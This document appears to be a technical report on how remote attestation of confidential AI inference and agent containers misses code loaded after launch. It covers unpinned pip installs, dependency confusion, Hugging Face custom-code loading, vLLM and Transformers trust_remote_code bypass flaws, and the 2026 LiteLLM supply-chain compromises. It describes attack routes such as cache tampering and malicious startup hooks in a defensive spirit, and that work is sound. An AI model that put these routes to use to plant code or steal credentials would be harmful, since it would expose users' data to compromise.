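# Code that AI agent containers load after launch, and whether attestation can cover it

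## What a container's measurement covers and where it stops

In remote attestation, a computer gives an outside party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. This is most useful when people send sensitive data to a machine that somebody else owns. A hospital that wants a language model in a rented data centre to summarise patient notes would ordinarily rely on contracts and the provider's good conduct. With attestation, the hospital can check before sending anything that the machine has started a specific, known program and that the processor keeps the program's memory out of reach of the machine's owner. Microsoft has an inference service of this kind, and Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point to similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

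Attestation evidence mostly describes what a machine loaded when it started, but AI services keep loading code afterwards. An inference server, the program that runs a model and answers requests, may fetch Python packages, model files that contain code, and small programs for the graphics processor. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may download new tools while it works. Whether the evidence covers any of this later code depends on a chain of hashes that begins in the processor and usually ends at the container image.

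### From the processor to the virtual machine

A cloud server normally runs many customers' virtual machines (VMs) under a hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among them, and the hypervisor can read everything in their memory. A confidential VM is one whose memory the processor encrypts and protects from the server's operator. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. In AMD's design, a separate security processor on the chip makes a fresh encryption key for each VM and never gives it to the hypervisor (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The hypervisor still schedules the VM, carries its disk and network traffic, and can switch it off.

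The hospital can't learn from encryption alone what is running inside the VM. To find out, it needs the launch measurement, a hash of the VM's initial contents that the security processor computes before any of the VM's software runs. A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one byte of the data gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same value.

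The security processor builds the launch measurement page by page. For each page of initial memory, it hashes a record containing the running hash, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The result becomes the new running hash, so the final value depends on the order in which pages are loaded as well as on their contents.

The same construction, the extend rule, turns up throughout attestation. A measurement register is a protected value that software can only extend with new hashes, never set freely, and each extension follows one formula:

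new register = hash(old register, new hash)

If the register starts at zero and two files arrive, with hashes *a* and then *b*, it ends at hash(hash(0, *a*), *b*). If the files arrive in the opposite order, it ends at hash(hash(0, *b*), *a*), and if the first file never arrives, it ends at hash(0, *b*). These three values are different, which lets a verifier check a log of events that comes from an untrusted source. Phala's *Verify your application*, a guide for customers who run containers in Intel TDX machines, has the verifier start from 48 zero bytes, fold in each logged hash in order, and compare the result with the register value in the signed evidence. If someone has reordered the log or deleted a line, the values differ. However, this only protects events that some trusted program hashed, because a file that nobody hashed leaves the register unchanged.

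The security processor puts the finished launch measurement into an attestation report of about a kilobyte and signs it with a key unique to the chip and its firmware version. The party checking the report, called the verifier, traces that key back to AMD's certificates, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it computed in advance. The report also has 64 bytes for data the VM chooses, such as a random number from the verifier, which shows that the report is fresh, or a hash of the VM's own encryption key, which shows that the connection ends inside this VM.

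In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the small file system the kernel starts from, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. Asad and colleagues state that it does not cover file systems that the VM mounts from disk, code that the VM downloads over the network, or any change in the VM's running state.

### From the virtual machine to the container

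Most AI services ship as containers. A container image packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, in a stack of layers, and a container is a running instance of an image. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters of machines, groups them into pods. The containers in a pod start on the same machine and share network and storage. An image's digest is a hash that identifies its exact contents, but a tag such as "nginx:latest" can point to one image today and another next month, which is why Phala tells verifiers to insist on digests.

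The launch measurement does not include the container image. Providers boot the same generic VM for many different workloads, and the image arrives once the VM is up. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, refer to this as the image gap. The usual way across it is a container policy: attested rules inside the VM that say which images, commands and mounts the pod may use. (A mount makes a disk or folder from elsewhere visible inside the container.)

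Johnson, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Parma*, worked out such a policy for Microsoft's cloud, where it underlies the confidential version of Azure Container Instances. The chain has five links:

1. The customer writes the policy. At launch the host, meaning the cloud provider's own software on the physical machine, puts the policy's hash into a "host data" field of the attestation report, which nobody can change afterwards.
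2. The VM boots. Its kernel and its guest agent, the program inside the VM that starts containers, are part of the launch measurement.
3. The host hands the policy's text to the VM, which hashes it and compares the result with the host data field.
4. The host supplies the image's layers as virtual disks. The guest agent accepts a layer only if the policy lists its root hash, and dm-verity, Linux's mechanism for integrity-checked disks, verifies the data as the container reads it. The layers must also be in the order that the policy gives.
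5. The host asks for the container to start. The guest agent compares the command, environment variables, working directory and mounts with the policy and refuses if they do not fit.

The untrusted host supplies both the policy and its hash, but it can't alter the policy undetected. If it changes the policy and keeps the correct hash, the check inside the VM fails. If it also changes the hash to match, the signed report contains the wrong value, which the verifier will find.

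Measuring the first container once would not be enough. Johnson and colleagues describe a host that starts the expected containers, waits until a key server has checked the attestation report and released the customer's data key, and only then adds a malicious container. They argue by induction that their design prevents this. The VM starts in a measured state, and every later change the host can request, from mounting a disk to dumping a stack trace, has to pass a check in the policy, which cannot change after launch. So no sequence of requests can lead to a state that the policy does not allow. On Nvidia's Triton inference server, the encrypted VM itself had a performance overhead of 26%, and the policy added about 1%.

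The induction covers requests from the host to the guest agent. Most of the problems with code loaded after launch arise because a program inside the container can download a script and run it without making such a request, and so without triggering a policy check.

### How verifiers use the chain today

The main open-source implementation is Confidential Containers (CoCo), a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). It treats the Kubernetes control plane, the software that decides which pod runs where, as an adversary. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes this choice as fundamental to CoCo's trust model. In CoCo, unlike in Parma, the host does not handle the image files at all. The VM downloads and unpacks them, as Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum explain in *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (2024).

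The policy is included in a configuration document called Init-Data. At launch, the host writes the document's hash into a field of the hardware evidence. On AMD and Intel machines, the pod fails to start if the document doesn't match the hash. The sample policy in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* permits only one digest of the nginx web server and lets outsiders run only one harmless command in the container.

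*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) reduces the verifier's job to three comparisons. The launch measurement must match its expected value, which establishes that the right guest software and policy engine are running. The policy field must match the hash of the expected policy, and the image digest written in that policy must match the expected image. Contrast, a similar commercial product, automates much of this. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, a coordinating program that also runs in a confidential VM checks each pod against a manifest of permitted launch measurements and configuration hashes.

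What a match guarantees depends on the policy. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, the generated policies in Contrast guarantee that the command and its arguments are the ones the owner specified, the image layers are exactly those seen when the tool generated the policy, no unexpected environment variables appear, and nobody outside can start extra processes in the container or send data to its standard input. According to the same page, the host can still start containers in any order, leave one out, or drop environment variables. Volumes other than the container's root disk have no integrity checks, so the policy can fix where a shared disk appears in the container but not what the disk contains.

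Other policies are much looser. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to run CoCo's default permissive policy in production. A verifier that checks only hashes cannot determine how permissive a policy is, so someone has to read the policy before adding its hash to the list. *TrustMee* (2026) reports that the rules CoCo's own verifier uses for its final appraisal receive the policy's digest but not its text.

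CoCo's designers could instead have recorded every request to the guest agent and replayed the record later, an option Kulke (2025) considered in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*. This would work somewhat like Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which logs the hashes of files that programs use. The approach is difficult because not all confidential hardware has registers that software can extend after launch, some requests vary unpredictably, and the log is hard to check. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) rejects extending a hardware register for every pod for similar reasons: the value would keep changing, the log would grow without limit, and a verifier would need the complete history of admitted pods to make sense of it.

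These are good reasons for a policy, but a policy limits what the host may do without recording what the container later loads. Kulke said long-running language-model inference may need continuous measurement, and concluded that "policy is maybe not fully adequate."

### Runtime code in one pod

Runtime code is anything that arrives or is generated after the container starts and that determines what the service executes. It includes program files as well as written instructions for an agent, because those instructions determine which commands the agent will run.

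An imaginary pod offers an AI assistant to the hospital. Its image contains Python, an inference server and an agent program, and its policy fixes the image digest, the start command and one mount, a shared disk for cached files. The start command runs a script from the image. The script installs a Python package by name from a public package index. It then loads a model repository, which is a folder containing the model's weights, its configuration and sometimes Python code. Next it compiles GPU kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the graphics processor, and saves them on the shared disk for the next start. Compiling code at run time, just before it is needed, is called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. The script then starts the agent. Some hours later, the agent adds a skill, which is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a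 task.

| Step | Bytes that the launch evidence fixes | Bytes that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container starts | Image layers, start command, location of the mount | Contents of the shared disk |
| Package installation | The installer and the package's name | The package and whatever else it pulls in |
| Model loading | The loader and the repository's name | Weights, configuration, any Python code in the repository |
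| Kernel compilation | The compiler and kernel sources, if they are in the image | The compiled result, and kernels left on the shared disk by an earlier run |
| Agent adds a skill | The agent program | The skill's instructions and scripts |

The package step shows how this can mislead. The policy fixes the text of the start command, which installs a certain package. If the package index serves one version on Monday and another on Tuesday, the command, launch measurement, policy hash and image digest all stay the same. When the hospital performs Imamura's three comparisons, everything matches on both days, even though it has talked to two different programs.

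The ban on extra processes doesn't help either, because it applies only to requests that come through the guest agent. The script inside the container can still start any number of processes.

### Fixed by the image, fixed by a pin, or not fixed

Launch evidence covers a piece of code in the pod if it narrows that code down to particular bytes, which it can do in two ways.

The simpler way to cover code is to include it in the image. The inference server's own files are in the image layers, the policy lists the image digest, and the hardware evidence contains the policy's hash, so a verifier who knows the image also knows the code in it.

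The other is a digest pin, a hash in measured content that a later download must match, so the launch evidence covers the download as firmly as if it were part of that content. Container images rely on the same principle. According to the image specification of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), anyone who has received a digest securely can check content from an insecure source by recomputing the digest. Shiina and colleagues pin their model this way. The attested image contains the expected model revision and file digests, and a loader compares the separately downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with them before it lets vLLM, a common inference server, load the model.

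Checking a downloaded file against a hash works only if the hash is in measured content. A checksum that the pod downloads from the same server as the file doesn't show that the file is unaltered, because whoever changes the file can also change the checksum. The checking program must also be measured, and it must check each file before anything uses it. The list of hashes must cover every file that can affect execution. A list that pins the weights but not the repository's Python code leaves out the more dangerous part.

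Pins also need ongoing maintenance, because every update to the pinned file changes the measured content and requires a new expected value for each verifier. In C8s, Asad and colleagues find that lists of permitted images scale poorly across many short-lived workloads. They offer a looser arrangement in which the measured configuration contains a customer's public key and the VM accepts any image that the customer has signed. The evidence then identifies who approved the code, but no longer which code it is. That is enough for the customer who holds the key, but less useful to a third party who wants to know what code will handle its data.

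Nothing else is fixed. In the example pod, the package, the model repository and the skill can all change unless someone pins them. This is common in practice. OpenClaw, an agent framework with a public registry of skills, writes downloaded skills straight into the agent's workspace without a signature check or a list of hashes, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that the initial measurement include every skill and tool that a session may use. That requires knowing the full set before the agent starts, which rules out agents that pick up skills as they work.

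### Who could use the gap

A pod with a backdoor in its package can produce the same launch measurement, policy hash and image digest as a pod without one, so the verifier cannot tell them apart. Unmeasured code may still be harmless. The package in the example is very probably the one its author meant to publish, and the skill may do what its description promises. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether it is benign. A measurement is evidence of good code only if it can be traced to source that someone has audited and can rebuild, but it does at least identify the specific code to audit.

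Once loaded, bad runtime code runs inside the encrypted memory, next to the users' data. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum write that CoCo is not designed to protect against adversaries already inside that boundary.

The service's operator, who chose the start command, is best placed to exploit this. An operator could publish a clean image for anyone to audit, then use a package update to deliver code that copies prompts. Parma's threat model is mainly about the cloud host and leaves end users to decide whether the policy is acceptable. Imamura goes further and treats the developer as the adversary, which is the right assumption wherever users rely on attestation because they don't want to trust the company that runs the service.

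Even if the operator is honest, the package publisher may not be. A publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can release a new version that every pod installs at its next start. The registry that distributes packages, models or skills can do the same without the publisher's knowledge, and could in principle serve altered files to only one customer. For container images, the digest prevents this. Phala's guide describes a compromised registry whose altered image fails the digest check. Unpinned downloads lack this protection because there is no expected digest to compare them with.

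The remaining candidate is anyone who can write to the shared disk, which could be another pod, a storage administrator, or the cloud host, which in Parma's threat model can tamper with any disk it supplies. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) found that configuration files, image layers and runtime parameters often sit outside the protected environment even when the application's code runs inside it. In the example pod, the disk holds compiled kernels from the previous start. If the disk has no integrity protection of its own, replacing one of those files changes what the graphics processor executes the next time the pod starts, without changing the image, the start command or the policy.

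## Python packages installed when the container starts

The start script in the hospital's pod first runs a package installer. Python's two widely used installers are pip, which ships with the language, and uv, a faster replacement from the company Astral. By default, both download from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone with an account can publish. Suppose the script runs "pip install litellm". LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to language models, and some agent frameworks install it as a dependency.

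The launch evidence covers pip and the text of the install command, but not what the package index sends back. Pip has to look up the package name, choose a version, work out its dependencies, download all the packages, and unpack or build them before Python can import them.

### Looking up the name

The start command fixes the package's name and usually the addresses of the indexes to search. However, according to pip's *User Guide*, the list of requirements can be a file on a web server, and the evidence then covers only the list's address. An operator can also set the index address in an environment variable. This is a poor place for it because the host can drop environment variables in Contrast, and pip would then search PyPI instead of the operator's private index.

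Many AI services need more than one package index. *GPU*, the installation guide for the vLLM inference server, gives a pip command that uses PyPI and a second index for PyTorch, the library vLLM runs on. According to pip's manual, pip checks all indexes without giving any of them priority and takes the best match by version number. The vLLM guide treats this as a nuisance, because pip passes over a development build on the extra index when PyPI has a later release. pip's manual calls the same behaviour unsafe for private packages. An attacker who publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public index can get it installed in place of the private one. This attack is known as dependency confusion, and Astral's *Compatibility with pip and pip-tools* cites a case from December 2022 involving the package torchtriton.

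uv searches the extra index first and stops at the first index that has the package, which prevents the attack as long as the private index does have it. However, vLLM's own uv commands for development builds on AMD and Intel GPUs add an option called "unsafe-best-match", which restores pip's behaviour. A verifier can find that option in the attested command, and so learn which rule the installer followed, but not which file the rule selected.

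The guide also recommends an option that makes uv detect the machine's GPU driver and choose a matching PyTorch index. Two uncompromised containers with the same start command can therefore install different builds of PyTorch if their drivers differ.

### Choosing versions and files

If the command names no version, pip installs the latest one that satisfies the constraints. If the image already contains the package, pip keeps that version unless the command includes "--upgrade". Some of vLLM's commands get the latest release number from GitHub and build the download address from it, so the script that the verifier approved contains no version number.

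Dependencies add to the uncertainty because each package lists others, often with a range of acceptable versions. Astral gives the example of requesting two web libraries, FastAPI and Starlette, without specifying versions. At the time, the newest releases were FastAPI 0.110.0 and Starlette 0.37.2, but that FastAPI required a Starlette below 0.37. An installer could satisfy the request with the newest FastAPI and Starlette 0.36.3, or with the newest Starlette and FastAPI 0.1.17, a far older release. According to Astral, neither pip nor uv guarantees the exact set, and a new release of one small dependency can change the set for everyone who installs later.

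Even a version number does not identify a single file. A release often includes several wheels (archives prebuilt for particular Python versions and platforms) and a source distribution, which pip has to build before installing. Pip picks the file listed in the index that best fits the container.

### Code that runs before any import

pip only has to unpack a wheel. With a source distribution it has to run a build, and the package's publisher controls much of what the build does. pip's *Build System Interface* describes the sequence. pip creates a temporary environment and installs the build tools that the package asks for. It then calls functions in those tools, first to produce the package's metadata and then to produce a wheel, which may involve compiling C or C++ code. In older packages, the build executes a script called setup.py that can contain any Python code. All of this happens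 inside the confidential VM before the inference server has imported anything.

Packages can run code even while pip is still choosing versions. According to pip's developer notes, pip sometimes has to build a package to determine its dependencies. A version that pip tries and then rejects may therefore already have run code in the container.

pip also downloads build tools when it installs a package from source, and these leave little trace. Veracode's *Devious Python Build Requirements* (2024) describes installing the cryptography package this way. pip fetched six packages for the build and deleted the temporary environment afterwards. Only the two that cryptography also needs at run time appeared in the final list of installed packages. Most lock files, which record the packages that a project uses, also left out the build tools. pip-compile could include them, but not the tools needed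 to build those tools.

Operators can mostly avoid the problem by refusing source distributions with pip's "--only-binary :all:" option. Only one of the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI lacked a wheel when Veracode checked. However, Astral notes that pip doesn't apply the option to packages fetched directly from a URL.

### Four ways to write one requirement

How much the evidence covers depends on how the operator writes the requirement.

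| Requirement | What the launch evidence fixes | Can containers with identical evidence run different code? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare name: `litellm` | The name | Yes, whenever someone publishes a new release of LiteLLM or a dependency |
| Exact version: `litellm==1.82.6` | The name and version number | Yes, because dependencies can change and the index supplies the file |
| Exact versions with hashes for every dependency, wheels only | The set of files that pip may install | Only if the list permits several files for one package |
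| Package built into the image | The installed files | No, unless the start script replaces them |

Pinning an exact version protects against unexpected changes in new releases, but the operator still has to trust the index. pip's *Repeatable Installs* warns that a version pin relies on the index not letting a package change without a new version number. PyPI prevents publishers from replacing a file, but until July 2026 they could add a file to an old release, and some projects did so to support new versions of Python. Someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious wheel to a release from years ago, in a format that pip would prefer over the existing files. A container set to install that exact version would have installed the malicious wheel.

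PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes most of this gap. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known abuse of the gap. The change disrupted little, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI tells users not to rely on the new rule yet, because it hasn't defined the rule formally or given installers a way to check whether a release is closed to new files.

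Hashes let the operator, rather than the package index, determine which files pip will accept. Pip's *Secure installs* says that a single hash anywhere in the requirements list turns on hash checking for the whole installation. Every requirement and dependency then needs a hash and must be pinned to an exact version, URL or file path. If the list omits a dependency, pip stops with an error. The hashes must be in the operator's own list, so those that PyPI supplies with its download links don't count.

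A verifier should check the start script for commands that let pip or uv install packages without checking their hashes. If someone deletes one hash from a list, pip refuses to continue by default, but since version 26.2 its "--no-require-hashes" option makes it check only those packages that have a hash. According to its source code, uv does this by default, so it installs the package unchecked unless the command includes "--require-hashes".

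A hashed source distribution is weaker than a hashed wheel, because the hash fixes the source but not the tools that build it. In a discussion mwchase opened on pip's issue tracker, another user reported in 2021 that pip did not check hashes for build tools even with "--require-hashes". PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), from the group that maintains pip, says that ordinary constraints files no longer affect the build environment since version 26.2, and operators have to use the separate "--build-constraint" option.

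pip's cache adds a further complication. When pip reuses a wheel that it built earlier, it compares the expected hash with that of the original source archive, which it reads from a file in the cache. If the cache is on the pod's shared disk, someone who can write there could replace the wheel and leave the recorded hash alone. On the documentation's description of the check, pip would accept the replacement. Refusing source distributions avoids this too, as long as the operator also keeps previously built wheels out of the pod.

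### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a previously compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and put no malicious code in the project's public source, so an audit of the source on GitHub would not have found it.

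Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens, encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's server file, so it ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also included a file ending in ".pth". Python processes such files whenever the interpreter starts, and they can contain code. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to trigger the malicious code, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

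LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anybody reported them. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published a timeline. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that period. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 installs, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs fetch the latest version each time.

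If the hospital's pod had started at 10:30 that day, it would have installed a clean copy of LiteLLM. If it had started at 11:00, it would have installed a malicious one, and the launch evidence would have been identical. The malicious code could have read any key that the pod received after passing attestation and kept in a file or environment variable.

The hospital could not have found out later from the launch evidence either. A pod that started during the attack would have kept running the malicious version after PyPI removed it, and a fresh attestation report from that pod would still have matched, because the random number in that report only proves when the hardware signed it. If the hospital had rerun the start command to investigate after the removal, it would have received a clean version.

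Pinning LiteLLM to an exact version from before the attack would have protected the pod, but pinning only an agent framework that left its LiteLLM version unpinned would not have. LiteLLM says such frameworks were one way users received the malicious code. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its builders had pinned the dependencies.

Prebuilt images are not always safer. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers struck LiteLLM again in October 2026 and distributed malicious versions through both PyPI and Docker. A verifier who still expects the old image digest will reject such an image, but one who has approved the new digest without checking the contents will accept it. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) reports that this version also used Python's startup hooks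 and loaded further code from a remote server, which a hash of the package would not have covered.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that attackers hijacked the Python package for Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a credential stealer that ran every time Python started.

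### Why operators still install at startup

Operators may leave PyTorch and its GPU libraries out of the image because they take up gigabytes, and an image without them is quicker to build and cheaper to store. In Confidential Containers, where each VM downloads its own image, this saves less than it appears to, because the pod must still download the same packages before it can serve users.

Matching the GPU driver is a stronger reason. vLLM contains compiled code that doesn't work with other versions of PyTorch or of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, and the project publishes separate builds for CUDA 12.8, 12.9 and 13.0. By choosing at startup, an operator can use one image on machines with different drivers. (The guide's next command downloads compiled GPU kernels, which depend on the CUDA version too.)

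Installing packages at startup also delivers fixes quickly. vLLM publishes a wheel for every change to its code, usually within an hour or two, and an operator whose server keeps crashing may not want to wait for a release. Users can request the wheel for a particular change by putting its commit hash in the download address. Unlike a digest pin, the commit hash doesn't guarantee which file is installed, because it identifies a state of the source code and the server could send any file from that address. To pin the file, the operator has to add the wheel's own hash.

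Hash pinning makes all of this slower. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) locked two packages and their dependencies and got a 519-line file. If an image runs on several kinds of machine, the list needs hashes for each build, and someone has to regenerate it for every urgent fix. An operator could still match packages to the driver by putting one hashed list per CUDA version in the image and letting the script choose among them. With three lists, containers with identical evidence might run any of three builds, but an auditor could examine all three beforehand.

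PyPI also recommends an easier precaution, a "cooldown" that makes the installer ignore packages less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked both March versions of LiteLLM, but it also delays security fixes unless the operator overrides it. A cooldown does little for attestation because the same command still installs different packages from one week to the next.

Operators who want fixed packages without maintaining hundreds of hashes can use pip to collect a project and all its dependencies, already compiled, into one directory. If the operator packs that directory into an archive and puts the archive's hash in the image, the start script can check the hash and then install the packages with index access turned off. The archive generally works on only one operating system and processor type, and someone has to rebuild it for every update. Preparing it takes most of the work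 of building the packages into the image.

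## Model repositories that bring their own Python code

Once its packages are in place, the hospital's pod loads a language model. The operator gives vLLM the name of a repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The repository contains the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a configuration file called config.json, and the files of the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. It may also contain Python files, which vLLM may run in the same process that handles the patient notes.

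Developers publish Python with their models because a configuration file can only describe designs that the loading software already supports. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a new way of encoding word positions. Its weights are useless without code that applies them, so the developers ship both. The study found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories, or 1.74%. Some of these may load without their custom code, because the count includes any repository with a Python file of a certain name. Of these repositories, 64.4% are for text generation, which is what the hospital needs, and the well-known reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is among them.

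### How a configuration entry leads to running code

Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for loading models, has a mechanism for such repositories, and vLLM uses it too. It has four steps:

1. The library downloads config.json and reads an entry called "auto_map". As Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows, the entry pairs standard roles, such as "AutoConfig" or "AutoModel", with a repository name and the name of a Python class.
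2. The library checks a setting called trust_remote_code. If the setting is off, the library should go no further with the custom code.
3. The library downloads the Python file that defines the class and saves it in a cache folder.
4. Python imports the file, and the library builds the model from the class. Importing a file executes all its top-level statements, so code can run before there is any model.

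The imported code has the same access to prompts and keys as the rest of the server.

The trust_remote_code switch is off by default in both Transformers and vLLM. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. In the online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, many users wrongly thought the switch only allowed the library to load metadata.

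If the operator turns the switch on, the attested start command contains the setting and the repository's name, but none of the code. The publisher can therefore change the code without changing the launch evidence, as with a bare package name in a pip command. A verifier can confirm from the command that the switch is off, but vLLM has had three flaws that let a repository's code run even then.

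### Three flaws in vLLM

The first vulnerability, catalogued as CVE-2025-66448, became public in December 2025. Some models combine several parts, such as an image model attached to a language model, and their configuration has a section for each. vLLM's configuration class for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models read the auto_map entry in the image section and loaded the class named there without checking the switch. The entry could point to a second repository, so someone auditing the first might have found no Python in it. GitHub's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config* (2025) lists all versions before 0.11.1 as affected.

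CVE-2026-22807 followed in January 2026. When vLLM chose a model's class, it loaded the code referenced in the auto_map entries, again without checking the switch. This happened during server startup, before vLLM handled any requests, so an attacker needed no access to the service, only influence over the model repository or a local copy of it. OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.14.0 as affected.

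The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, became public in March 2026. Two of vLLM's own model files, for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5, always loaded certain components with trust_remote_code set to true, regardless of the operator's setting. According to OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026), the existing fixes for the two earlier flaws covered different parts of the code. Versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 are affected, and 0.18.0 has the fix. The security company Rapid7 describes the same flaw in the same two files as CVE-2026-4944.

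The version ranges overlap, so a verifier who knows which vLLM version is in the image can look up its flaws:

| vLLM version | Flaws that could run a repository's Python with the switch off |
|---|---|
| 0.10.1 to 0.11.0 | All three |
| 0.11.1 to 0.13.0 | CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-27893 |
| 0.14.0 to 0.17.1 | CVE-2026-27893 |
| 0.18.0 | None of the three |

The function in vLLM that loads such classes now requires its caller to supply the trust setting. This prevents the mistake behind CVE-2026-22807, where the calling code omitted the setting, but not the one behind CVE-2026-27893, because a programmer can still hardcode the setting to "true".

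### Later cases in Hugging Face's libraries

Hugging Face's own libraries had similar flaws in 2026. In CVE-2026-4372, an internal field in config.json could make Transformers download and import code from another repository, even with the switch off. The field was meant to select an optimised version of one of the model's calculations. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that it affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with an optional package called "kernels", which is common on GPU servers. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026. Nearly three months later, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs.

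Another flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 affected the image-matching model LightGlue. According to OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the library read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration and used it when loading the model's inner parts. The repository's publisher could therefore override the user's refusal to run remote code. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more bypasses in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library.

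A milder case appeared in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved a repository's Python file to the cache before checking for consent. The check still stopped the file from running, so a Python file in the cache doesn't prove that it ran. Whether IMA would log an import is a separate question.

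### What a verifier learns from the switch

A verifier who reads "trust_remote_code=False" in an attested command learns which setting the operator requested. The verifier can't conclude from this that no remote code ran, because the setting only works if every part of vLLM and Transformers that loads code enforces it.

If the hospital had checked a pod running Kimi K2.5 on vLLM 0.14.1 shortly before the March advisory, it would have found the switch off and both published vLLM flaws fixed. The server could still have run Python from the model's repository.

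After the advisory, the hospital could have identified the pod as vulnerable if vLLM was part of the image, but it could not have determined whether the pod had run remote code, because the configuration arrived after launch. If the start script had installed vLLM without pinning its version, the hospital would not have known which version the pod was running.

The switch also doesn't cover every way of loading extra Python. vLLM's server options include one that loads a plugin from a given file path to parse the model's reasoning, and another that names a custom class for the server's worker processes. A verifier can see these options in the start command, but not the contents of a plugin file on the shared disk.

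### Pinning a model and its code

A pin is more useful to a verifier than the switch, because it limits which code can run even if the switch fails. Hugging Face stores repositories with git, which identifies each saved state, or commit, by a hash that depends on the contents of every file in it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends loading custom models from a specific commit, in case the publisher later changes the code.

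The relevant option in vLLM accepts a commit hash, a tag or a branch name, but only a commit hash fixes the version. A branch name such as "main", the default in Transformers, refers to the latest version the publisher saved. A tag such as "v1.0" doesn't usually move, but the repository's owner can move it. A start command that specifies "main" or "v1.0" therefore doesn't guarantee which version will load, even though it appears to.

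vLLM has separate revision options for the model, its code and its tokenizer, and uses the default version for any that the operator leaves out. The operator should set all three. Another option takes the configuration from a different repository or folder, which then needs a pin as well. None of these options changes the trust setting, although Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often confuse the two and believe that choosing a revision also enables trust, or the reverse.

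As with vLLM's wheels, naming a commit works as a digest pin only if measured software recomputes the hash from the downloaded files. Otherwise, the pod relies on Hugging Face or a mirror to send the right files, and on the cache to keep them unaltered. The study describes an attacker who alters cached files so that the server loads malicious code even though the original repository is clean. If the hospital's pod keeps its model cache on the shared disk, anyone who can write to that disk could do this. Offline mode, which stops the libraries from contacting Hugging Face, would make the pod depend entirely on the cache.

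Shiina and colleagues' loader avoids both problems by comparing each file with a digest in the attested image before vLLM starts. For a repository with custom code, the list of digests has to include the Python files, and it must be impossible to change the files from outside the pod between the check and the import. The digests should use a modern hash function such as SHA-256. Git commit hashes usually rely on SHA-1, and researchers have constructed two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

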